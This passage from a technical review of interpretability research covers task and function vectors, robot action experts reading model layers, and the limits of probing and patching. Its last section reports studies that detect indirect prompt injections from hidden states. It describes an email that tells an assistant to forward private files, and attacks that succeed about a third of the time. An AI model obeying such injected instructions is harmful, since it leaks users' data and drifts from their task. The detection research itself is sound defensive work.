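The models discussed so far use the final hidden state only to predict a token. Some models also pass hidden states to a second network, whose errors help to train those states. In a common design for image segmentation, the model writes a special token, and a separate decoder turns that token's last-layer state into the outline of an object.

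Such a state needs little information to predict the next token, which may be the same full stop in every answer. Producing the outline takes much more, because the state has to specify which object to mark. The extra information can be mostly in the scores of tokens too improbable to appear in the text. Clusters in these states could reflect the object or its location, and would be weak evidence about models trained only to predict text.

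In many robot models, a vision-language model processes the instruction and camera images, and a second network, often called an action expert, produces the movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert has access to the instruction and images only through the states it receives from the vision-language model. If those states don't distinguish "pick up the apple" from "pick up the can", the robot can't respond differently to the two instructions.

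NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) compared layers of a vision-language model as input to a robot's action module. The module generates 16 movements at a time by refining random noise in four steps, while attending to the vision-language model's states at every token position. States from a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than states from the final layer, and the released model uses layer 12. Inference is faster because the robot can skip all the layers above. The higher success rate may depend on the language model's weights having been frozen. Training on movements could not change its top layers, so they remained suited to predicting words.

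Training the whole model seems to change which layers are useful. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) tested action experts that read from different layers of a 40-layer model. Early layers transferred best when the weights were frozen, but after fine-tuning, policies did better with layers spread throughout the network. With full fine-tuning, two ways of choosing which layers feed a 28-layer expert gave success rates of 95.3% and 92.5%. In one configuration, an expert that read only the last 14 layers averaged 89.6%, so the top layers were still useful for control. Some of the other comparisons also removed layers from the model, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of where the expert reads.

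Several recent robot models use multiple layers of a vision-language model rather than a single one. *APT* (2026) feeds evenly spaced layers of Qwen3-VL into its action expert and learns a weight for each. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes three models, MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, whose action experts use all layers. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), each block of the expert attends to the keys and values of the corresponding layer, the vectors that the layer's own attention heads match against and copy from. The top layer's keys and values are computed from the output of the layer below, so the final hidden state plays no part in moving the robot.

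## Does a task vector hold a rule, a set of answers or a summary of the examples?

A vector that makes a model name capitals could work in at least three ways. It could specify a rule that the upper layers apply to the query. It could raise the scores of all city names, while the model's stored associations with the country determine whether it answers Paris or Rome. Or it could be a blend of the prompt's examples that the model uses as if it were a single example.

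If a task vector holds a rule, the view Hendel and colleagues favour, two tasks with the same possible answers should have different vectors, and one task should have much the same vector whether the prompt conveys it through examples, an instruction or multiple-choice questions. If the vector is only a set of answers, it should decode to those answers, and any other vector that makes the same words more likely should work just as well. If it is a blend of the examples, it should reflect incidental features such as their language and layout, and it should fail on tasks that no single example can convey. The right account may well differ between tasks.

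### Which words the vectors decode to

The table lists some of the highest-scoring tokens that the logit lens produces from Hendel and colleagues' hidden states and Todd and colleagues' function vectors. The hidden states come from translating into English and forming gerunds, while the function vectors come from translating into French and forming the past tense.

| Task | Hidden state, LLaMA 13B | Hidden state, GPT-J | Function vector, GPT-J |
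|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Paris, capital, cities, London | London, Paris, Berlin, Tokyo | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London |
| Translation | English, translate, grammar | other, name, the, true | fragments of words |
| Verb forms | reporting, habit, Writing | getting, storing, working | received, changed, killed |
| Previous letter | alphabet, preceding, e, y | b, c, v, g | – |
| Antonyms | – | – | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate |

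In LLaMA 13B, several of the decoded tokens name the task, even though a word like "translate" never occurs in the prompt. In GPT-J, the same method on the same tasks mostly gives possible answers. Pythia 12B fits neither pattern, since its task vector for capitals decodes to "the", "in", "a" and several single letters. This may only mean that the lens decodes that state poorly.

Even the task names are ambiguous, because "cities" and "English" describe the answers as well as the task. "Preceding" and "negate" are better evidence for a rule because they describe how the answer relates to the query.

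### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues tested whether the favoured words are enough to make a function vector work. They passed the vector through the readout, kept the 100 most probable tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution over those 100. They also built a second vector to match the distribution over all 50,000 or so tokens. They then added each vector to prompts without examples.

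| Task | Original vector | Copy of top 100 words | Copy of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |

The 100-word copy barely helps with antonyms, since GPT-J averages 5.5% on these six tasks with no vector. Capitals are the exception, where the 100-word copy reaches 58.1%. This makes sense if the model mostly needs prompting to name a city and can pick the right one itself. The full copy does worse on capitals, but the standard deviations over random seeds are 18.5 and 15.1 points, so the order could be chance.

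By the readout equation, a perfect full copy would be the original vector, apart from its length. The last column therefore isn't evidence that the antonym vector merely encodes a list of more than 100 words. The actual copies lose accuracy even though their KL divergence from the original is below 0.015 on every task, presumably because improbable tokens barely affect the divergence and because the length is free to change. The experiment is good evidence that a function vector is usually more than a short list of likely answers, but it doesn't distinguish a rule from a blend of examples.

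### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If function vectors hold rules, arithmetic on them might produce new rules. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. Their vectors combine into a vector for a task that none of them demonstrates:

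v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

The table compares such composed vectors in GPT-J with vectors from examples of the combined task. Unlike the earlier figures for function vectors, these figures cover every query, including those that GPT-J gets wrong when given examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from examples | Composed vector |
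|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name its capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the company that makes it | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector beats the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and on three it also beats the full prompt. But it hardly works for antonyms or translation, and it recovers only a third of GPT-J's ability on past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from the context and transforming it may be separate mechanisms. That would explain why the vectors can be added, but not why the composed vectors work poorly for some transformations.

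The successes are hard to explain if a task vector holds a set of answers. The difference between the vectors for copying the first item and copying the last is enough to redirect the model from the first country to the last. Yet the two tasks have the same possible answers, so under the answer-set account that difference should be almost zero. If the lists have five countries, a general push towards their capitals would produce the right one about 20% of the time, whereas the composed vector does so 60% of the time.

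### The vector as one blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues work out what a blend of examples could and couldn't do. They analyse linear transformers, whose attention has no softmax, on tasks of the form y = Wx. The model has to infer the matrix W from example pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). One attention layer can do this with a single step of gradient descent, which gives the estimate

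W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of yᵢ. A sum of several terms can map different inputs to vectors that point in different directions.

When arrows separate inputs from outputs, the researchers prove that training can settle at a solution in which the state at an arrow is a weighted sum of the examples. It has an input part x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and an output part ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ. In a new prompt without examples, this state acts as the single example x̄ → ȳ, so the estimate becomes

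W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ

which has rank one however many examples went into the blend.

That is too little for most two-way mappings. Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter, so that W has to turn x ("a") into y ("A") and y back into x. A rank-one matrix turns both into multiples of one vector, so x must be a multiple of y, say x = cy. Then

y = Wx = cWy = cx = c²y

and c has to be 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings left are copying (x = y) and reversing the sign (x = −y).

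Suppose x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). With both examples in the prompt, the estimate is yxᵀ + xyᵀ, which swaps the two vectors correctly. An equal blend of the two examples gives the single example (1, 1) → (1, 1). The estimate then turns either letter into (1, 1), halfway between "a" and "A".

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B with ten examples per prompt. In the two-way tasks, the examples went in both directions.

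| Task | Forward, vector | Backward, vector | Both ways, full prompt | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present to gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
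| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The results fit the theory, including its exceptions, if antonyms count as a change of sign. In the letter task, the model could find the right letter but not the right case, much as in the two-dimensional example. The full prompt's score also falls, to 54% for French and 52% for past tenses, so the vector doesn't explain all of the drop. The letter-case result is the cleanest because the full prompt's score is perfect on that task.

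The same failure could also occur if a task vector holds a rule. If the model has one rule for capitalising and another for lower-casing but none for swapping, a prompt with both kinds of example might produce a mixture of the two rules, which would also be right about half the time. The antonym task would not fail this way because one rule already covers both directions.

Taken literally, the linear argument also rules out a task that a real model can do. A rank-one matrix turns France and Japan into multiples of the same vector, so it couldn't map countries to their capitals, but Hendel and colleagues got 82% on capitals from LLaMA 7B with one patched vector. The upper layers of a real model evidently contribute knowledge that a single matrix doesn't contain.

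The evidence that the vector forms as a weighted sum is more direct. When Dong and colleagues altered one example at a time, later examples changed the vector more than earlier ones, by amounts close to the weights their theory predicts. It is less clear whether the model then treats the vector as an example. In LLaMA 13B, one vector in an otherwise empty prompt did better than one ordinary example on translation (74% against 58%) and linguistic tasks (85% against 56%), and about as well on factual knowledge. These results make "a single example" a loose description of the vector, but they don't refute the account, because a blend of ten examples could be less ambiguous than any one of them.

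The theory also suggests fixing this by inserting several vectors, so that the estimate can have a higher rank. In prompts with four examples, inserting a vector at every arrow instead of only the last one raised accuracy on two-way tasks only slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts with 20 examples of each of several tasks, mixed in random order. In one set, the examples were addition problems with the answer written in digits, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B then gave the correct answer in one form a probability of 52%, and in each of the other forms between 11% and 22%. So a single final hidden state can hold the answers to several tasks at once. After the first token, the model tends to continue with only one of those answers.

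The probabilities don't always follow the number of examples. When a prompt contained equal numbers of examples for naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalising its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital. A small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch was better calibrated. Within each training prompt, the answer was always the character at one fixed position in an eight-character string. When the answer was the second character in half of a test prompt's examples and the sixth in the other half, the model split its probability about evenly between the two, although its training had included no mixed prompts.

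The researchers also extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B and projected them onto the two axes that best separate the tasks. When the prompts mixed three tasks in equal shares, the vectors lay near the middle of the triangle formed by the pure tasks' vectors. When the prompts mixed two tasks, the vectors lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those two tasks. This resembles the result from the small transformers whose states followed the posterior weights of the tasks, although projecting onto two chosen axes hides any difference in other directions.

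To test whether averaging is enough, Xiong and colleagues patched in a weighted average of two pure vectors:

v = λ · v(task 1) + (1 − λ) · v(task 2)

The model gave probability to both answers. But it gave more to irrelevant tokens than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities of the two answers followed λ less closely. Averaging can produce a mixture of tasks, but it doesn't fully explain what the model does with mixed examples.

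These results fit all three accounts, because a model could average rules, answer sets or examples. But the vectors for copying the first number of a pair and copying the second were separate, even though the two tasks have the same possible answers. This counts against the idea that a task vector holds only a set of answers.

### The same task in another format

Function vectors change a lot when the prompt's format changes, whereas a vector that holds an abstract rule should change little. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* reports that function vectors from open-ended prompts cluster by relation across two languages, but those from multiple-choice prompts all cluster together regardless of relation. Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors for one relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within a format, the average cosine similarity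 in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads that do keep the relation. They ranked heads by the same correlation with shared relations that they used for function vectors, and summed the outputs of the top heads into a "concept vector". These heads are at similar depths to the function-vector heads, but the two groups barely overlap, and the top five of each had no head in common in any of the four models.

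To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three antonym examples, two translations into French and a new word. When the new word was "salty", the unaltered model gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows what antonym vectors from different prompts added.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
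|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su" up 31 points, "dou" up 27 | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for sweet, and the bracket comes before an option letter. So the function vector reproduces the form of the answers in its source prompts, along with the relation where the format allows it. Both the answer-set account and the blend-of-examples account predict something like this.

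This is a single query, but the concept vectors also had more consistent effects across formats over all seven relations. Their effects were generally smaller, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples. Patching between formats, for example from open to multiple-choice prompts, again identified the function-vector heads. Llama and Qwen models therefore represent relations in a fairly abstract form, but different heads contribute most to the answer.

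Instructions are a useful further test because they contain no examples to summarize. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads whose outputs decode to a description of the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. They counted a head if at least one of its top ten tokens was on a list of suitable words in at least 10% of the prompts of one style. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. One head in layer 16 decodes to "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a series of country–capital pairs. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head decodes to "companies".

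The criterion is lenient, and a head might meet it by repeating the word in question, which the instruction often contains. Patching is a stronger test. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from questions about currencies did not produce the same improvement for capitals. Depending on the task, the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

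Part of the task representation is thus independent of the prompting style, which a pure blend of examples can't explain. This independence is weaker evidence for a rule, because "cities" and "companies" are again types of answer. It also doesn't extend to function vectors. Yang, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues in which instructions and examples produced function vectors from mostly different attention heads.

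The same heads help explain some errors on ambiguous prompts. One prompt pairs Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then ends with the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, as the query. The model outputs "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the missile's country and its maker, so the examples fit two tasks. Such prompts activated the heads for a product's country more strongly, and the heads for its maker less strongly, than unambiguous prompts did.

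### Reproducing the effect of the examples

Researchers can also judge a task vector without deciding what it represents, by measuring how closely it reproduces the final state or the prediction that the full prompt would have given.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give every attention head a weight of its own instead of selecting a few heads. To each layer l they add

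v(l) = Σ ω(l,j) · ā(l,j), summed over the heads j in that layer

where ā(l,j) is the same average output as in a function vector. They adjust the weights ω by gradient descent until the model answers well, and leave the model itself unchanged. On prompts without examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 53.5% on antonyms, compared with 35.2% for a function vector, and 53.5% on translation into French, compared with 23.4%.

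To find out why this works, Saglam and colleagues used small GPT-2 models that infer numerical functions from examples. These models do badly when a prompt has more examples than any prompt in training. The researchers compared the last hidden states on such long prompts with those at the longest training length, where the model performs best. For linear functions, the KL divergence between the two distributions of states was 1.10 with no vector, 0.65 with a function vector and as low as 0.30 with a learned vector. They conclude that the learned vector works by making the final states more like those of a model that performs well. But they compared whole populations of states, which could match even if many individual queries ended up with the wrong state.

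Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compare predictions query by query. Their measure is

d = average over queries of KL(prediction with examples ‖ prediction with the vector)

where only the probabilities of the possible labels count. They computed it for four existing types of task vector on four classification datasets in two models. A lower d went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. The measure needs no correct answers, only the model's own predictions.

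Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to make d small, and it operates on the final hidden state. For 256 unlabelled queries, they record this state with 30 examples in the prompt and again with none. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, gives a matrix M such that

h(with examples) − h(without) ≈ M · h(without)

For a new query, they run the model without examples and add M · h(without) just before the readout. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average accuracy of 75.5% over eight datasets, compared with 63.5% for the unmodified model without examples and 82.7% with them. Hendel's method reached 70.8% and function vectors 66.8%.

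They call the added term a task vector, but unlike the others, it changes with every query and is produced by a matrix with about 17 million entries. It can only shift the label scores directly, but unlike a copied final state, it preserves the query's own information. Its success suggests that even without examples in the prompt, the final state often contains enough information to choose the right label, and that a linear correction can make that information usable.

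The corrections can also come from a larger model. With corrections from Qwen-2.5-72B, the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B rose to 80.0%, from 73.6% with its own. The exception was TREC, a dataset of questions to sort by type, where accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. With examples in the prompt, the larger model scores only 75.4% on TREC, while the smaller one scores 87.0%, so a drop would be expected if the corrections carry over the larger model's predictions, including its mistakes.

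## When does readable task information show what the model is doing?

A classifier can often identify the task from a hidden state that has no effect when copied into another run. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states at the same tokens for two properties. A state is identifiable if a linear classifier can name its task, and transferable if copying it into a run on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

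### Readable at many tokens, transferable at few

Li and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models. Each example in a prompt has the form "Q: Germany", followed on a new line by "A: Berlin". The 14 simple tasks include naming capitals, giving antonyms, picking the last of five words and counting the fruits in a list of three. Examples from every task share five tokens: the "Q", its colon, the line break, the "A" and its colon. The model predicts the answer from the second colon, so the hidden state there corresponds to Hendel's task vector.

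To measure identifiability, they trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and token on 75 states per task and tested it on 25 others. To measure transferability, they applied Hendel's patching procedure to each of the five tokens, always overwriting the same token in the new prompt, and searched for the best layer for each one.

Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all five tokens. Transfer worked at the second colon, usually in the middle layers, but gave close to zero accuracy on most tasks at the other four tokens.

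Vocabulary could explain some of the task identification, but accuracy stayed high on nine list operations that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or picking its first word. These tasks still differ in length. A classifier given only the number of words in the query and the answer could sort the nine tasks into five groups and would identify the correct task 56% of the time.

The upcoming answer is less likely to explain the differences between tasks at most of these tokens. After "Q", the model should predict a colon in every task, so the top prediction does not distinguish the tasks there.

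The information at the other tokens also resembles the information at the second colon. In layer 29 of the largest Gemma model, classifiers trained only on the other four tokens identified the task at the second colon 100% of the time for most tasks, and 75% of the time for list operations, where chance is about 6%. Since the second colon shares this readable signal with tokens that don't transfer, it must also contain something else that makes transfer work.

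A plausible reason is that a classifier needs only a trace of the task, while a transferred state must cause later layers to apply the task to a query. A state patched in at "Q" comes before the query, so it can help only if the second colon later attends to it. In ordinary runs, the second colon probably doesn't need to do this, because attention heads can bring it task information directly from the example answers, as they do in GPT-J. Li and colleagues suggest that training favours setting up a task only when the model needs it, but they didn't test this.

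Even at the right token, task vectors do not always work. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples gave higher accuracy, roughly tracking the accuracy of the full prompt. On the other two, counting colours and counting fruits, vectors from 32-example prompts recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy in all three Gemma models, although the models themselves improved a lot with more examples.

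### Transfer across 36 models

The two 2023 studies of task and function vectors covered only a few model families. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a much wider range of models, as part of a study of 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages.

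They compared accuracy with a vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
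| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures overstate how well the vectors work. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues tried every combination of eight head counts, eight strengths and all layers (2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model) and took the highest score on only 50 test words. The measure also doesn't subtract the model's accuracy without a vector. Even so, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in nearly a quarter of the pairs, and task vectors failed to do so in nearly a third.

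Some models did not respond at any layer. Function vectors often failed on translation from English into another language, and worked especially badly in Gemma 2 27B. Task vectors were more reliable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences. They could not run task vectors on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of software changes.

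The number of heads needed also varied. For capitals, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to come close to its best result. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect, and kept improving up to 512, half of its heads. So a few heads don't explain how models in general pass on the task.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that a model has no representation of the task. The models in these pairs could learn from the five examples, so information about the task must have affected their answers. That information may have been spread over several layers or positions, in which case a single vector at a single layer couldn't reproduce it.

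### Tasks that need several vectors

Most of the tasks discussed so far have one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a set of 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input–output pairs, from instructions such as rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole. They tested Hendel's method on Llama-3-8B and used a language model to grade the answers.

Task vectors worked best at around layer 15 of 32, but their success depended heavily on the task. Patching in one vector was enough for the model to translate a sentence into French or classify a headline as sport. When the task was to label each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the patched model only repeated the list in different orders, while the model given the full prompt produced the labels. Across the dataset, patched answers scored higher on format than on correctness.

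To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues gave the model descriptions of cars and had it extract three attributes in a fixed order, as in {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. They compared an ordinary task vector, inserted once at the arrow before the answer, with a series of subtask vectors, where they patched each position in the answer with the state from the matching position in the last example's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct token over 100 descriptions.

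| Token to predict | No vector | One task vector | Subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference. The subtask vectors raised every probability, but the attribute names are weak evidence because they are the same in every example. A state that held only the upcoming word "color" would also make the model output "color". The values are stronger evidence because they can differ between examples. The example's car might be green and the new one red, so the vector must have made the model take the color from the new description.

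Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma and Qwen with prompts that combine different tasks. For example, "upper, Greece, artists" calls for an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so the answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the colon before the answer supported only the first of these tasks. When they patched each comma in the answer with the state from the matching comma in an example, the next word was right 30 to 46% of the time in Gemma and 20 to 29% in Qwen. The words after that were almost never right. Patching the commas with states from the colon had practically no effect.

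A single vector can fail when the rule changes partway through the answer. Length alone is not the obstacle, since one vector was often enough for the model to produce three antonyms in a row. A single vector can also fail for other reasons, including the limit on two-way mappings and the tendency, seen with the bracket strings, to keep a whole history instead of a summary.

In the car task, the final hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts an opening bracket, as it would for any task with the same output format. In a plot of final hidden states, different extraction tasks could therefore lie close together at that position and separate only later, when the model generates the attributes.

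### What an intervention adds

The examples in a prompt influence many hidden states as well as the output, so the task may be perfectly decodable from a state that has no influence on the answer.

Amnesic probing is one way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe has found. It removes that information and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the original 2021 study found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task.

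Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that in one small model, readable information did not always affect the output, and information that affected the output was not always readable. They trained a 12-layer image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model has a position for each patch of the image and an extra one, CLS, which collects information for the final classification. They probed each position for the total count and also copied hidden states between runs on images with different counts.

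| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Count hard to read, patching changes the answer | Count over 90% readable, patching has no effect |
| CLS | Count about 90% readable, patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

If the classifier reads only CLS, the top-layer states for the shapes can't affect the answer, just as the top-layer states at earlier tokens of a prompt can't affect the next word. In the middle layers, copying the state of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one made the model answer "two", although a probe could recover little about the count from such states. But patching rarely restored the full count in images with three or four shapes. Huang and Chang conclude that patching identifies which positions matter, but not whether they hold reliable information about the task or only an intermediate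 signal.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for the depth at which a readable distinction starts to affect a language model's behaviour. Each prompt contained a command that was either an instruction to carry out or part of a note to summarise. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a linear probe at the last token told the two cases apart with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the relation between quotation marks and roles was reversed for the test. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation performed at chance.

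They then took the direction d that separates instructions from data and used it to patch another set of prompts, in which the user asked for either the weather or a calculation. With h as the original state and h(donor) as the state from the other request, the new state was

h′ = h + (d · h(donor) − d · h) · d

where d has length one. This changes the state along d and nowhere else. In layers 8 to 16 it never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22 it did so in 82 to 98% of cases, while replacing everything except the component along d changed only 4 to 7%.

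The result shows that the late layers are sensitive to this direction. It doesn't show that the model chose a tool by checking whether the text was an instruction, because both requests were instructions. By that depth, the direction evidently also carries information about which tool comes next. Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the direction, not of the role itself.

### How patching can mislead

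Replacing a whole state transfers everything in the donor state, including the format and the answer as well as the task, and erases what was there before. Li and colleagues mention this loss as a possible reason why counting tasks transfer badly, since the overwritten state may have held information from earlier layers that the model still needed.

A patch with no effect is also hard to interpret. In the image model, the CLS state in the middle layers contained the count, but later layers could still collect the original count from the shapes and overwrite the patch. The model may therefore use the count in the CLS state during an ordinary run, even if patching it changes nothing.

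Patching only part of a state carries a subtler risk, because the result may be a state that the model would never produce. Yu and colleagues note that such edits can activate dormant or divergent pathways. A small example shows how. Suppose a state has two entries, (x, y). The first is 1 for capital questions and −1 for antonym questions, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model name a capital. The direction (1, 1)/√2 separates the two tasks perfectly. Patching an antonym state along it from a capital state gives

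(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The model now outputs a capital, but it never uses the first entry, and the second carries no task information in any normal run. Copying the whole capital state, (1, 0), would have changed nothing, so comparing a whole-state patch with a direction-only patch can expose the problem. In Yu's experiment, patching the whole state had a somewhat larger effect than patching the direction alone, which makes this explanation less likely there.

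Adding a task vector at high strength can also push a state out of its normal range. Da Silva and colleagues multiplied some function vectors by as much as 64. If a vector is a tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it, multiplying it by 64 leaves the original state with only 2.4% of the squared length of the sum. The next layer's normalisation would then scale the sum down, leaving little of the original content. A good score at such a strength may be weak evidence of how the model represents the task in ordinary use.

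Patching in random vectors of the same length helps test whether an effect comes from general disruption. In the smaller Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that patching the matching state at layer 18 changed the difference between the two tools' logits by 25.5, while a random direction changed it by −0.87. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but the patch could still create an unusual state that happens to produce the right behaviour, so it also helps to check whether patched states lie near ones the model produces itself.

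### Detecting instructions from outside the user's task

Reading a task from hidden states can be useful even if nobody knows how the model uses that information. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a command to forward private files. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the model may drift from the user's task to the attacker's.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detect this by comparing two hidden states at the last token, one after the model has read only the user's task and one after it has also read the outside text. They subtract the first from the second and train a linear classifier on the difference, so the classifier doesn't need to know the user's task in advance.

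Their dataset has over 500,000 examples. Each pairs a question or other task with a paragraph, and some of the paragraphs contain a hidden extra instruction. The test set included harmful requests and jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
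| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.933 |

The last column provides rare evidence about final hidden states, or at least about differences between them. An injected instruction is still easy to detect there, though in the two Llama models it is harder to detect than in earlier layers. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, so the final state could reflect the start of that list. In a preliminary test on Mistral without that ending, single-layer probes performed equally well.

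Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the classifier only detects questions in the text. They rewrote the injected questions as natural parts of a paragraph, with phrases such as "you may be wondering", and used these paragraphs as clean examples. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC fell to 0.577 at layer 7 but stayed at 0.989 or above from layer 15. So the deeper layers distinguish an instruction from a mention of the same question, although the two are also worded differently.

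For a second detector, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a network to measure the distance between the two states. The distances were similar whether or not the model went on to execute the injected task. They did vary with context, however. When Mixtral had to summarise chat logs, increasingly firm orders to ignore any instructions in the logs reduced the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level of clean text. The researchers say it is still unclear whether the states capture the meaning of the task or more structural features of the text.

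A probe can detect that a model has read a prompt injection without showing whether the model obeyed it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, as they worked through simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They labelled a hidden state positive if the model had just read an injection, whether or not it obeyed. On unseen applications, attacks and system prompts, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. That layer was as early as the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and close to halfway up in GLM-5.2.

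The models nevertheless often followed the injections. In difficult settings, attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 34.6% of the time. When Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning each time the probe detected an injection, the success rate fell to zero. The model did not reliably use the information the probe could read without an explicit warning.

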